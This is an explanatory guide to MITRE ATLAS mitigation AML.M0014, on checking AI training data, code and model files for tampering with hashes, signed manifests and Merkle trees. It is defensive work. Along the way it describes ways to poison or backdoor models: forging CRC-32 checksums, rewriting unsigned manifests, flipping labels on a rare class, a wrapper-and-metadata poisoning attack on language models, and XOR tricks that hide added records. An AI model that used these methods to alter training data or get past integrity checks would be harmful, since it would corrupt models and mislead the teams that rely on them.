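# Verifying AI artifacts against tampering in data pipelines (MITRE ATLAS AML.M0014)

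## What AML.M0014 asks for and which attacks it answers

A machine learning model's behaviour depends on its training data and labels, the code that cleans and converts that data, and the settings and software packages the code uses. The files that contain these are called AI artifacts. They often sit in shared storage for months and pass through several programs and teams before training begins, and anyone who can write to one can change what the model learns. Artifact verification means checking, before using a file, that it has not changed since somebody approved it.

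MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists this practice as mitigation AML.M0014, "Verify AI Artifacts". ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2020. It contains tactics (an attacker's goal at some stage, such as gaining initial access), techniques (ways of reaching the goal), mitigations (defences, each linked to the techniques it works against) and case studies. Companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike have contributed to it through Secure AI, a project MITRE set up in 2024.

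### The definition

MITRE's one-sentence definition tells defenders to verify "the cryptographic checksum of all AI artifacts" to confirm "that the file was not modified by an attacker". A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file's contents. The defender computes the hash when approving the file and records it as the reference value, then computes it again before use and compares the two. MITRE doesn't specify which hash function to use, where to keep the reference values, who may set them, when to compare, or what to do when the values differ.

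The phrase "all AI artifacts" is broad. When MITRE describes how attackers collect public artifacts, it includes the software stack for training and deploying models, training and testing data, and model configurations and parameters. On that reading, both a label file and the script that wrote it are artifacts.

MITRE created the entry in April 2023 and last revised it in December 2025. An older copy of MITRE's catalogue names the entry "Verify ML Artifacts" and uses "machine learning artifacts" in the definition, but the wording is otherwise identical. That copy includes mitigations from March 2025, so security documents from before then, and some from after, will use the old name.

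MITRE also lists the phases of an AI project in which each mitigation applies. For AML.M0014 these are Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, and AI Model Engineering, which run from choosing the data to training the model. MITRE does not list it under evaluation, deployment or monitoring. The listed phases suit a data pipeline, since nearly all of its work happens in the first two.

### The five techniques it answers

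In the July 2026 release MITRE links AML.M0014 to five techniques, up from three in the older copy.

| Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Models (AML.T0002.001) | Acquires public models to study or to use in an attack |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Gets into a system through compromised hardware, data, software or models |
| Data (AML.T0010.002) | Compromises a public dataset, or the labels that an outside service produces |
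| User Execution (AML.T0011) | Relies on a user to load or run a malicious or unsafe artifact |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Makes or alters an artifact so that it does harm when the victim loads, runs or uses it |

The first link fits poorly, because the victim's checks don't affect an attacker who downloads a public model to study it. MITRE's note on that link is about keeping unsafe models out of the system, which would suit the supply-chain technique for models (AML.T0010.003) better. The other four links make sense. In the notes for supply chain compromise and data, the aim is that unsafe artifacts "will not be introduced to the system", while for the two execution techniques it is that they "will not be executed" there. Checking a file only on arrival doesn't meet the second aim, because the file may change in storage before it is used.

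MITRE does not link AML.M0014 to Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), although hash comparison can detect one form of it that MITRE describes, in which an attacker changes data after gaining access to a training pipeline. The link may be missing because hash comparison cannot detect the other form MITRE describes, in which the dataset is already poisoned when it arrives.

Neither the definition nor any of the five notes mentions data pipelines or transformation logic, meaning the code, configuration and software environment that turn raw data into training data. The neighbouring mitigation, Code Signing (AML.M0013), does concern code, but MITRE places it in the Deployment phase and describes it in terms of binaries and applications. A script that filters training records therefore fits each entry only in part, because it runs during data preparation, where AML.M0014 applies, but is code,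 which is the subject of AML.M0013. The best support in the text for putting it under AML.M0014 is the Unsafe AI Artifacts technique, where MITRE names configuration, tokenizer metadata and pre-processing logic as things an attacker may alter. Those examples are components bundled with a model, so applying the entry to a team's own pipeline code extends the text, though in a natural way. MITRE revised many ATLAS entries on 31 July 2026, so readers using a later release will need to check this one again.

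### An example pipeline

Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000,000 records. They sit in 1,000 files of 1 GB, so each file holds 1,000 records of about 1 MB and the whole collection comes to 1 TB. The records go through four steps before training:

1. Parsing extracts the usable content from the raw files.
2. Filtering drops duplicates and unwanted material.
3. Labelling attaches a category to each record.
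4. Tokenising cuts the content into the numbered units that the model reads.

An attacker wants to alter 250 of the records, or 0.025%. The attacker may have stolen an employee's password; MITRE notes under its Valid Accounts technique that stolen credentials may give write access to artifacts used in development.

Reading through the data is a poor way to find the change. A reviewer who reads 1,000 records picked at random has about a 22% chance (1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000) of seeing any of the 250 changed records, and would still have to recognise it as wrong. If the attacker scatters the changes at random, they land in about 221 of the 1,000 files, but a careful attacker could fit them all into one file.

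### Hashes

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any practical size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The inputs differ by a single bit, but the hashes have no visible relation. Changing one character in one record of a 1 GB file also gives the file a new hash. The reference values for the example's 1,000 files, which hold 1 TB of data, take up 32 KB.

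Since there are far more possible files than there are 256-bit values, different files with the same hash must exist. The check works because nobody can find them, and cryptographers split this requirement into two properties:

- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given a file *x*, nobody can feasibly find a different file *x′* with H(*x′*) = H(*x*), where H is the hash function. For an ideal function with an output of *n* bits this takes about 2^*n* attempts.
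- **Collision resistance.** Nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Here the attacker chooses both files, so every new attempt can match any earlier one, and the cost falls to about 2^(*n*/2) attempts.

For SHA-256, the easier of the two attacks requires about 2^128 attempts. A machine computing a billion billion hashes a second would need about ten trillion years.

The attacker in the example needs a second preimage, because the team has already approved the file that the attacker has to alter. A dishonest data supplier needs only a collision, because the supplier can prepare two versions of a file, one harmless and one harmful, with the same hash. The supplier delivers the harmless version, and the team inspects it and records its hash as the reference value. When the supplier later swaps in the harmful version, the hashes match.

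MD5, an older hash function with a 128-bit output, has this weakness. Cryptographers have known how to produce MD5 collisions since 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce one in seconds. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on MD5, so it would probably still stop the attacker with the stolen password, but it would not stop the supplier. A team has no good reason to accept that weakness when SHA-256 is available everywhere.

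CRC-32 is much worse. It is a 32-bit checksum designed to detect accidental errors in transmission and storage, which it does well. But it is linear, so flipping particular bits in a file of fixed length always changes the CRC in the same way, whatever the rest of the file contains. An attacker can edit a record, calculate the resulting change in the CRC, and solve a small set of equations for four bytes elsewhere in the file that cancel it. The computation is practically instant. MITRE's word "cryptographic" excludes CRC-32, and a team should read it as excluding MD5 too.

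### Signatures, and why the choice of word matters

MITRE mentions a checksum in its definition of AML.M0014, but refers to "proper checking of signatures" in its notes on all five links. Comparing hashes shows whether a file is the same as the one used to produce the reference value, but not where that value came from. A signature also lets the team establish who approved the file.

The difference determines whether the check detects the attack in the example. Suppose the team keeps its reference values in a manifest, a list of the 1,000 file names with the hash of each, and stores the manifest in the same place as the data. The attacker alters the 250 records, computes new hashes for the affected files and writes them into the manifest. At the next check all 1,000 files match, so the team detects nothing even though it has followed the definition exactly.

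A signature closes this route. The approver holds two related keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The approver computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the manifest, and anyone with the public key can check the result. RSA, one of the older signature methods, is simple enough to work through with toy numbers:

1. The approver starts from two secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. This pair is the public key.
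2. From the primes the approver derives the private number 27. It works because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40.
3. Say the hash of the manifest, cut down to toy size, is 9. The approver raises 9 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 4. That is the signature.
4. The pipeline cubes the signature: 4³ = 64, which leaves 9 on division by 55. This equals the hash of the manifest, so the signature is valid.

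If the attacker rewrites the manifest, its hash changes to, say, 13. The old signature still gives 9, so the check fails. To pass, the attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. The approver can compute that number, 7, directly with the private number, but with a modulus as small as 55 anyone can find it by trial. Real RSA keys use a modulus of 2,048 bits or more, along with padding rules that the toy version lacks. With both, nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature on today's computers without the private key.

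For this to work, the pipeline must verify signatures against the approver's public key, since an attacker can create another key pair and produce a valid signature with it. The approver's private key must also be out of the attacker's reach, which is one of the problems signing systems exist to solve.

A team can also defeat the manifest attack without signatures by keeping the manifest somewhere the attacker cannot write. This works inside one organisation with tight access control, but less well when data crosses between organisations, because each recipient then needs its own trustworthy channel for the reference values. With signatures, the recipient needs the public key only once, and the signed manifest can travel with the data over any channel. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says that signing lets recipients confirm that a model came from the expected publisher and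 that nobody has tampered with it since. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) likewise treats signing as a way to verify a model's authenticity and its provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it. A sensible reading of AML.M0014 is that teams should compare hashes to detect changes and sign the reference values so that an attacker cannot replace them unnoticed.

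### Tampering and poisoning

Tampering is an unauthorised change to an artifact after the team has recorded its reference value. Poisoning is planting harmful content in training data, before or after that point. The two overlap, and hash comparison defends only against tampering.

MITRE's catalogue includes a case study of a 2020 security lapse at the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A misconfigured server let anyone register an account on the company's source code repository, where an outside researcher found production credentials and the keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE adds that someone with access to training data could make the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose. If someone with write access tampered with the data, reference values stored where the leaked keys gave no access would expose the change.

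Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and a coordinated group of users sent it abusive messages until it produced similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The users did not need to break into storage or alter stored files, because they sent the messages through the chat channel Microsoft had provided. In another MITRE case, somebody generated many mutated variants of one ransomware sample and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share malware. Some variants would not run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family. Hashing the messages or samples on receipt would not have exposed either attack, because the data did not change afterwards.

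Applied to the example pipeline, the distinction looks like this:

| What the attacker does | Tampering? | Poisoning? | Does hash comparison detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits 250 records in the approved files | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker can also replace the reference values |
| Plants 250 records in a public source before the team downloads it | No | Yes | No: the reference value describes the poisoned file |
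| Corrupts the labelling service so that it returns 250 wrong labels | No | Yes | No: new labels have no earlier reference value |
| Adds a line to the approved labelling code that changes 250 labels | Yes | Yes | Only if the team also hashes the code |
| Swaps an approved software package for one that steals passwords | Yes | No | Only if the team also hashes the package |

In the second case, verification helps the attacker, since it preserves the poisoned files exactly as they came. Other entries in the catalogue address that problem, including AML.M0007, on finding and removing poisoned training data, and AML.M0025, on keeping a history of each dataset's source and modifications. The third case does not fit well with MITRE's own mapping. MITRE links AML.M0014 to the Data technique, whose description includes an attacker who modifies labels while the labelling service is generating them.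 A signature from the service would expose changes made on the way to the customer, but not labels that were already wrong when the service signed them.

The fourth case is specific to pipelines. All 1,000 raw files are untouched, so they match their reference values. The labelled files are new and have no earlier hashes to compare against, because every pipeline step is supposed to change the data. To detect the extra line, the team needs a reference value for the code. It also needs evidence that this code, and no other, produced the labelled files. That evidence can come from an attestation, which is a signed statement naming a step's inputs, code and outputs.

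## Listing the artifacts and choosing where to check them

A team can record reference values only for files it knows about, so the work starts with an inventory. Most cybersecurity programmes also start with one, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) points out. An inventory written from memory will probably cover the datasets and the model but miss some of the small files in between. Working backwards from the training job is safer. For each step, the team lists what the program reads and what it needs to run, then does the same for whatever produced those files, until it reaches things that came from outside.

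In the example pipeline, the training job reads tokenised files, which the tokenising step made from labelled files using a script, a configuration file and a tokeniser file. The script imports software packages and runs inside a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its installed programs. The labelled files came from the labelling step, which has its own script and settings, and so on back to the 1,000 raw files. On Linux, a tracing tool such as strace can list every file a step opens, which often reveals a few that people had forgotten.

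| Artifact | Who can usually write to it | What an undetected change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The supplier, the download job, anyone with write access to the storage | Put chosen content into the training set |
| Labels | Annotators, the labelling service, storage administrators | Teach the model the wrong category for chosen inputs |
| Scripts | Developers who can merge code, the system that installs it | Alter records on every run while the raw data stays intact |
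| Configuration | Often more people than can change the code | Loosen a filter, or point a step at a different dataset |
| Dependencies | Each package's maintainers, the package registry | Run the attacker's code with the step's permissions |
| Container images | Anyone who can upload to the image registry | Replace any program the step uses, including the one that computes hashes |
| Tokeniser | Its publisher, the team's engineers | Make the model learn from content that differs from what reviewers read |
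| Intermediate files | The accounts that run the steps, anyone with access to shared storage | Change records after filtering or review |
| Model and its templates | The training job, release engineers, the hosting platform | Replace the model, or change its prompts and answers without touching it |

The middle column should record who can write to each artifact, which may differ from who is supposed to. MITRE describes a case in which the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries exposed on the internet. About 70% gave outsiders write access, and the images inside held more than 1,000 different AI models. In another case, a researcher created accounts on Hugging Face, a public model repository, that impersonated real organisations. Employees of those organisations asked to join and uploaded models, which the researcher could then replace. An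 inventory based on the official access policy would have missed the outsiders in both cases.

The column also shows where to cut write access. If one account runs all four steps of the example and can write to every location, a single stolen password lets an attacker alter every data file. If each step has its own account that can write only that step's output, an attacker who steals the filtering account can alter the filtered files but not the raw ones.

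### Why the small files belong on the list

Configuration files and templates are easy to leave out of the list because they look unimportant next to a terabyte of data. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines what an attacker can do with them when the defender verifies only the larger artifacts. The paper covers deployed language models, some of which also accept images. Applications normally surround such a model with a wrapper, code that puts the user's question into a prompt template and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its settings from a metadata file.

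In the attack, a malicious developer alters both the wrapper and the metadata, then publishes them with an unmodified model. Each file looks harmless by itself, and the behaviour changes only when the two match. Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen open and closed models with seven public datasets, covering 75 combinations of model and test condition. The conditions included clean files, a change to only one file, and changes to both. For safety, they used only harmless changes in behaviour, such as adding a visible banner to the answer.

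They then measured how often that behaviour still showed up in the final answer under different defences. For the five models in their main comparison the results were:

| Defence | Altered behaviour still present |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Scanning the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| Filtering prompts and answers | 68–76% |
| Signing some files, but not the wrapper or metadata | 75–82% |

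The other ten models gave similar figures: 90–100% with no defence, and 73–81% with partial signing.

A signature on the model's weights cannot affect a wrapper it does not cover, so a team should not count the lower percentages for partial signing in the last row as protection. In every configuration, the altered code ran whenever its conditions held. Arif and colleagues attribute the lower percentages to how the test displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, and they list partial signing among the defences that do not block the attack.

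The results from fifteen models are also weaker evidence than fifteen independent tests would be, because the altered code acts on the answer after the model has produced it. The choice of model hardly matters, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is closer to one demonstration repeated fifteen times, though one is enough to show that the gap exists.

Their main conclusion about coverage is that signing the whole bundle (weights, wrapper and metadata) and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack "by construction". They argued this but did not measure it. It holds if a trustworthy party signed clean files, but the attacker in the study publishes the complete bundle and so could sign it too. Whole-bundle signing stops this attacker only if users require a signature from the original publisher.

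Arif and colleagues also built a check that compares the wrapper in use with a trusted hash while the model is running. When the trusted hash came from a clean wrapper, the check blocked the attack and added less than 0.5% to response times. They acknowledge that it cannot help if the trusted hash came from a malicious wrapper. The check also ignores comments and spacing, including indentation. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition, so two scripts that behave differently could have the same hash. Pipeline scripts are often written in Python, so hashing their exact bytes is safer.

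The study covers deployment, so it applies to data pipelines only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Suppose the filtering script in the example skips its checks for any source on an exemption list in a configuration file. Someone reviewing either file alone may see nothing wrong, because the exemption feature seems reasonable and the list is only a set of names. If the team hashes only the script, an attacker can add a source to the list and send unfiltered records into training.

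### Keeping the inventory in an AI bill of materials

A spreadsheet could hold the inventory, but a standard format lets other tools read it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal list of the components in a piece of software. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft warns that an SBOM generated for an AI system may leave out training data, pre-trained models, weights and configuration. An AI bill of materials includes these as well.

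MITRE defines the AI bill of materials (mitigation AML.M0023) as a full listing of the artifacts and resources used in building the AI. It applies in the same three project phases as AML.M0014, but MITRE classes it as a policy measure and artifact verification as a technical one. MITRE doesn't mention hashes in the definition, so a team could follow AML.M0023 and still have nothing to compare its files with. Adding a hash to each entry lets the bill of materials serve as the manifest. Under Code Signing, MITRE also tells developers to sign the components of a bill of materials that track where models or data came from.

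Governments have started to ask for hashes as well. In May, the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials, in a project led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies. One of the seven groups of elements covers the identity and provenance of datasets used throughout a model's life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), lists hash values and hash algorithms among the elements and explains that the elements supplement the general SBOM requirements. SecurityWeek notes that they are not mandatory. In July, the American agency CISA and its partners issued revised minimum elements for ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of those partners, lists a hash value, a hash algorithm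 and the author's signature among the additions.

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for this inventory. CycloneDX came out of the OWASP security community in 2017, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* is now its formal specification. CycloneDX entries can describe models, source code and configurations as well as software, so one document can hold most of the inventory. A dataset's entry gives its name, version, publisher, location and a classification such as "public". The model's entry refers to the dataset's entry.

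In the worked example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, a text-to-speech model refers to an entry for its speech training data. The entry has a version, "SNAPSHOT", and a web address, but no hash. If somebody replaced the files at that address, every line of the document would still be correct. To detect the change, a team needs to add a hash, for which CycloneDX has an optional field. For the 1,000 raw files in the example, the simplest arrangement is one dataset entry containing the hash of the manifest.

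SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has a *Dataset* profile that covers how the data was prepared, what its characteristics are and how to access it. To conform to the profile, each dataset must have exactly one declared licence (the one its supplier states) and exactly one concluded licence (the one that the person compiling the record believes applies). Neither rule concerns integrity, and hashes are again optional. Some fields hold free text, such as *intendedUse*, which describes what the dataset is for. This description may help an auditor, but a program can't check it. Either format works for artifact verification if the team fills in the hashes.

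Some entries may have no known origin, such as a model downloaded years ago to help with labelling. Cisco has released a free toolkit that estimates whether models share an origin by comparing their structure and weights. In Cisco's own test, it classified 107 of 111 pairs correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. It recognised all the ordinary derivatives, including fine-tuned copies (models that someone has trained further). It is therefore useful for filling in a missing origin but unsuitable for detecting tampering, because an altered copy still counts as related.

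### Choosing the verification points

After listing the artifacts, the team decides where in the pipeline to compare hashes. Each check closes a window, a period when an attacker could change a file unnoticed. Suppose the raw files in the example arrive on day 0 and the four steps run between day 5 and day 21. Training lasts from day 30 to day 40, and the model goes into service on day 50.

The hashing times below are based on the assumptions that one processor core hashes 500 MB a second, the data stays at about 1 TB after each step, and the finished model is 10 GB.

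| Verification point | What it adds | Window left open without it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On receipt | Confirms that the files match what the supplier published | From publication to day 0 | 33 minutes |
| Before each step | Checks the step's input data, script, settings, packages and image | Day 0 to day 21 | 2 hours 13 minutes over four steps |
| Before training | Checks the tokenised files and the training code | Day 21 to day 30 | 33 minutes |
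| At deployment | Checks the model, tokeniser, wrapper and templates | From day 40 onwards | 20 seconds each time a server loads the model |

A later check cannot make up for a skipped earlier one. Suppose an attacker edits a raw file on day 3 and nobody checks it before parsing on day 5. The parser copies the altered records into a new file, and the pipeline records that file's hash as its reference value. Every later check against that hash passes, including the one before training. Hashing the raw files again on day 30 might reveal the edit, but the attacker could have restored the original on day 6.

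Each step should compute the hashes of its output as it writes the files. If the tokenising step finishes on day 21 but nobody computes the reference hashes until day 23, an attacker has two days to make changes that will look approved. A file can also change between the check and the moment a program reads it. Training in the example takes ten days, so checking everything on day 30 does not protect a file that the job first opens on day 38. The job can avoid this by copying each file to storage that the attacker can't reach, checking the copy's hash and reading from that copy.

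The checks require little computing for a project of this size. Sixteen cores could hash the full terabyte in about two minutes if the storage can deliver 8 GB a second, which shared storage often cannot. The checks probably take more of people's time. Because a mismatch should stop the job, somebody has to approve a new reference value for every legitimate change to a script or setting. If engineers adjust a configuration file five times a day, that means five approvals a day. A receipt check also requires a supplier that publishes hashes or signatures.

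A team that cannot run every check should still verify scripts, configuration, packages and images before each step. These are usually a few gigabytes at most, and one altered line in a script can affect all 1,000,000 records. Data checks matter most where files wait a long time in places that many people can write to. In the example, labelled batches might arrive from day 7 and wait until day 21 for tokenising, so the first batch would spend two weeks in shared storage. If parsing and filtering run as a single job that keeps its intermediate files on a disk no other account can write to, the team could skip the data check between those two steps at little risk.

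The deployment check is easy to overlook because MITRE does not list AML.M0014 under that phase. But the attack that Arif and colleagues studied leaves the training data and weights untouched, so the three earlier checks would not detect it. Wrappers and templates often change after release, so the deployment check needs to run every time the service loads them, not only on day 50.

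## Checking that data has not changed

To check data at a verification point, a program needs a manifest to compare it with. For the 1,000 raw files in the example, making and using one takes five steps:

1. The team stops all writes to the dataset and gives it a version number.
2. A program computes the SHA-256 hash of each file's exact bytes.
3. The program writes the manifest, with one line per file giving its path, size and hash. A header gives the dataset version, the hash function and the number of files.
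4. The team stores the manifest where the accounts that write the data cannot change it. This could be a repository with its own permissions, or storage that refuses to overwrite existing files.
5. At each verification point, a program hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The last step must also check for files that are not listed in the manifest. In its checking mode, the standard Linux tool sha256sum checks only the files listed there, so an attacker could put 250 harmful records in a new file, number 1,001, and pass that check. A training job that loads everything in the folder would then read them, so the job should open only the files on the manifest. The program should also compare paths as well as hashes, because otherwise an attacker could swap the names of a training file and a test file without causing a mismatch.

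The earlier timings assumed a cautious 500 MB a second. A processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions may reach 1 GB a second, which would let it hash 1 TB in about 17 minutes on one stream. If a core costs five cents an hour, that would cost less than two cents. At the same speed, a petabyte would take 11.6 days on one stream, but under three hours on a hundred.

Checking every file takes so little time that there is little reason to check only a sample. The attacker in the example can fit all 250 changed records into one file. Checking 100 files at random would save the team 15 minutes but have only a 10% chance of including that file.

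### Merkle trees

A manifest of files can show that file 417 has changed, but not which of its 1,000 records changed. The team could hash every record, but the list of hashes for 1,000,000 records would take up 32 MB, and anyone checking a single record would need a trustworthy copy of the whole list. A Merkle tree condenses the list into one hash called the root.

Four records are enough to show how it works, with a toy formula in place of SHA-256. To combine two numbers, the formula multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adds the results and keeps the last two digits.

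1. Hash each record. Suppose the four hashes, called leaves, are 12, 45, 80 and 33.
2. Combine them in pairs. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 5 × 45 = 261, so 61. The second gives 3 × 80 + 5 × 33 = 405, so 05.
3. Combine the two results: 3 × 61 + 5 × 5 = 208, so 08. This is the root, and the team records it as the reference value.

If an attacker edits the third record, its hash changes from 80 to, say, 27. The second pair now gives 46 and the root becomes 13, which doesn't match the original root.

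Someone who holds only the third record can check it too. Besides the root, they need the fourth leaf, 33, and the result of the first pair, 61. They hash their record to get 80, combine 80 with 33 to get 05, and combine 61 with 05 to get 08. The two extra numbers, 33 and 61, are the proof for that record. Each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, and 20 levels are enough for 1,048,576. A proof for one of the example's 1,000,000 records therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

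Small proofs are useful when a program reads records in random order over many days. The program can check each record as it reads it, which leaves no gap between checking a record and using it. A team that keeps the trees for two versions of a dataset can also find a single changed record in about 40 comparisons, by starting at the root and following only the branches that differ. But a pipeline that reads every file in full before training gets the same protection against tampering from a plain manifest, which is easier to build.

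A program should hash leaves and pairs of hashes differently, for example by putting a 0 byte before each leaf and a 1 byte before each pair. Otherwise an attacker could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

### One flipped label

A label is often stored in a different file from the record it describes, so the tree should cover both. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, shows how to do this for a model that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Each leaf is the SHA-256 hash of four joined items: the recording's identifier, its label, the hash of the sound file, and the hash of the spectrogram (an image of the sound's frequencies over time, which is what the model reads). If somebody changes a label from "truck" to "car", both file hashes stay the same, but the leaf changes, and so do the 14 hashes above it, up to and including the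 root.

Dahme also measured the effect of such flips by relabelling some trucks in the training data as cars, training the model three times at each level of relabelling, and testing it on unaltered recordings.

| Labels flipped | Overall accuracy | Trucks classed as cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | About 0% |
| 48 (0.5% of the dataset) | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 (1%) | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 (2%) | 86.4% | 95.7% |

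Overall accuracy barely changes because trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings. Even if the model misclassified every truck, accuracy would fall by at most 2.7 percentage points if the other classes were unaffected. A team that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss this.

The attack rate is less impressive than it looks because the training data contained only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips changed 26% of the class the attacker was targeting. Dahme acknowledges that the small class partly explains the result, and he tested only one compact model. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The highest level involves 192 flipped trucks, more than the training data contained. And if the clean model recognised trucks well, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet the reported accuracy did not change with 48 flips. Dahme attributes drops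 of this size to normal variation between training runs. Alternatively, the clean model may already have been mistaking trucks for something other than cars. The experiment supports the general point that a label attack on a rare class can stay hidden, but it does not establish 0.5% as a threshold for other datasets or models.

In a second version of the attack, Dahme also stamped a trigger, a small white square, on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks. The model misclassified 94.87% of trucks whether or not the square was present, so changing the labels was enough to cause the errors.

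The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it differs from the approved one. Dahme built this and showed it stopping on a poisoned label file, but did not measure its running time or test it against an attacker trying to get round it. Because of how hashes work, the program will detect any label changed after the team recorded the root. It would not detect false labels from a compromised labelling company, which Dahme lists as a possible attacker, because he computes the root after labelling and the approved root would already include them. Checking accuracy separately for each class, which he also recommends, could still reveal them.

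Teams that copy the leaf formula should mark where each item ends. If they join identifiers and numeric labels directly, "clip1" with label "10" and "clip11" with label "0" both become "clip110". Storing the length of each item in front of it removes the ambiguity.

### The same records in different bytes

A hash covers bytes, and the same record can take many byte forms. Most programs would treat these two lines of JSON, a common text format, as equivalent:

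`{"id": 17, "label": "cat"}`

`{"label":"cat","id":17}`

When somebody resaves a file with a newer compression library, converts it to another format or changes its line endings, the new file's hash is unrelated to the original's.

The team should hash the exact bytes for the check before use. Approved files have no reason to change between approval and training, so an unexplained conversion also needs investigating. When the team converts the data on purpose, it can show that no record changed by using a canonical form, a set of rules that allows only one way of writing each record. The rules fix the field order, character encoding, number format and marker for missing values. A program puts every record from the old and new files into this form and compares the hashes. If all 1,000,000 match, the team approves the byte hashes of the new files. The same method can compare the output of a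 re-run transformation with the original when only the storage format differs.

A canonical form must preserve everything that could affect the model, because an attacker can change whatever it discards without changing the hash. For example, if the rules remove spaces at the end of a line but the tokeniser keeps them, an attacker could use two of those spaces as a hidden trigger. The wrapper check by Arif and colleagues had a similar weakness because it ignored indentation. RFC 8785, a published canonical form for JSON, can also lose information because it treats every number as floating-point, which cannot represent all whole numbers above about nine quadrillion. Two long numeric identifiers that differ only in the last digit may therefore become identical unless the team stores them as text.

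Row order raises a similar problem, since a database may return the same rows in a different order on each export. The simplest solution is to sort the records by identifier before hashing the list. Some programmers instead combine the record hashes with XOR, a bitwise operation that gives the same result in any order, but this is unsafe. Two identical values cancel out under XOR, so an attacker could add any harmful record twice without changing the result. XOR also saves very little time, since sorting a million hashes takes about a second.

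The order of the records can also affect the model, because training processes them in batches. If the hash ignores order, the training job should shuffle the records itself, using a random seed the team has saved.

### Data that grows or shrinks

Many datasets grow after approval. If the team in the example adds a file of new records every night, the old files keep their reference values. Each new manifest repeats the old lines, adds one for the new file and includes the hash of the previous manifest. This links the manifests in a chain, so if someone alters an old one, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next.

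A continuous stream is never finished, so teams usually split it into batches, close each batch on a schedule, and hash it when it closes. Numbering the batches makes it easy to notice a missing one. A record has no reference hash until its batch closes, so with hourly batches an attacker has up to an hour to change a record unnoticed. One-minute batches shorten that window but add about 526,000 lines to the manifest each year. If the sender hashes each message and delivers the hashes over a separate channel, the team can check records as soon as they arrive.

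Lawful deletion is harder to check. European data protection law lets people demand, in many circumstances, that an organisation erase their personal data. Removing one person's record from file 417 changes the file's hash. If the team has only file hashes and has to destroy the old copy, nobody can later confirm that the deletion was the only change. With a hash for each record, a program can confirm that the new file's records match 999 of the old 1,000 hashes, that nothing was added, and that the missing hash matches an approved request. Approval matters because an attacker could also delete records. Removing most of the trucks from Dahme's data would probably damage the model much as relabelling them did.

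The hash that remains after a record is deleted may itself be a privacy problem. If the record was only a ten-digit phone number, one computer could hash all ten billion possibilities in under an hour and find the match. The team can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the record.

### What dataset tools record

Most teams will not write all this themselves, because dataset tools already record hashes. The tools differ in which hash function they use and what they hash.

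| Tool | What it records | Hash function |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Path, size and hash of each file or folder | MD5 |
| lakeFS | Pointers to data objects, arranged in a Merkle tree | SHA-256 for its own metadata |
| Hugging Face | Version history in Git, with pointers to large files | SHA-256 for large files, SHA-1 for Git's own records |
| Croissant | A description of the dataset and its files | Usually SHA-256 |

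DVC (Data Version Control) is a free tool that keeps the data in ordinary storage and puts a small placeholder file in Git, the version control system most programmers use for code. DVC supports only MD5 hashes in these placeholder files. MD5 has known collisions, so it is not enough to protect against a dishonest supplier.

For some web and cloud sources, DVC instead records an ETag, a version label that the server attaches to a file. On an ordinary website, the server's operator chooses the label, so an attacker who controls the server can serve a new file with the old label.

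DVC also saves time by not hashing every file on every run. According to DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, the tool stores each file's hash with its timestamp and inode (the number that identifies the file on disk) and uses them to avoid "unnecessary file hash computations". This works well for accidental changes. But an attacker who can edit a file in place can often restore its timestamp too, and DVC may then reuse the old hash. Replies in a thread on DVC's forum, *How to identify data corruption?*, disagree about whether the tool checks downloads by default, and one recommends turning on a "verify" setting for the remote storage. A team that needs protection against attackers should turn that setting on and keep a separate SHA-256 manifest.

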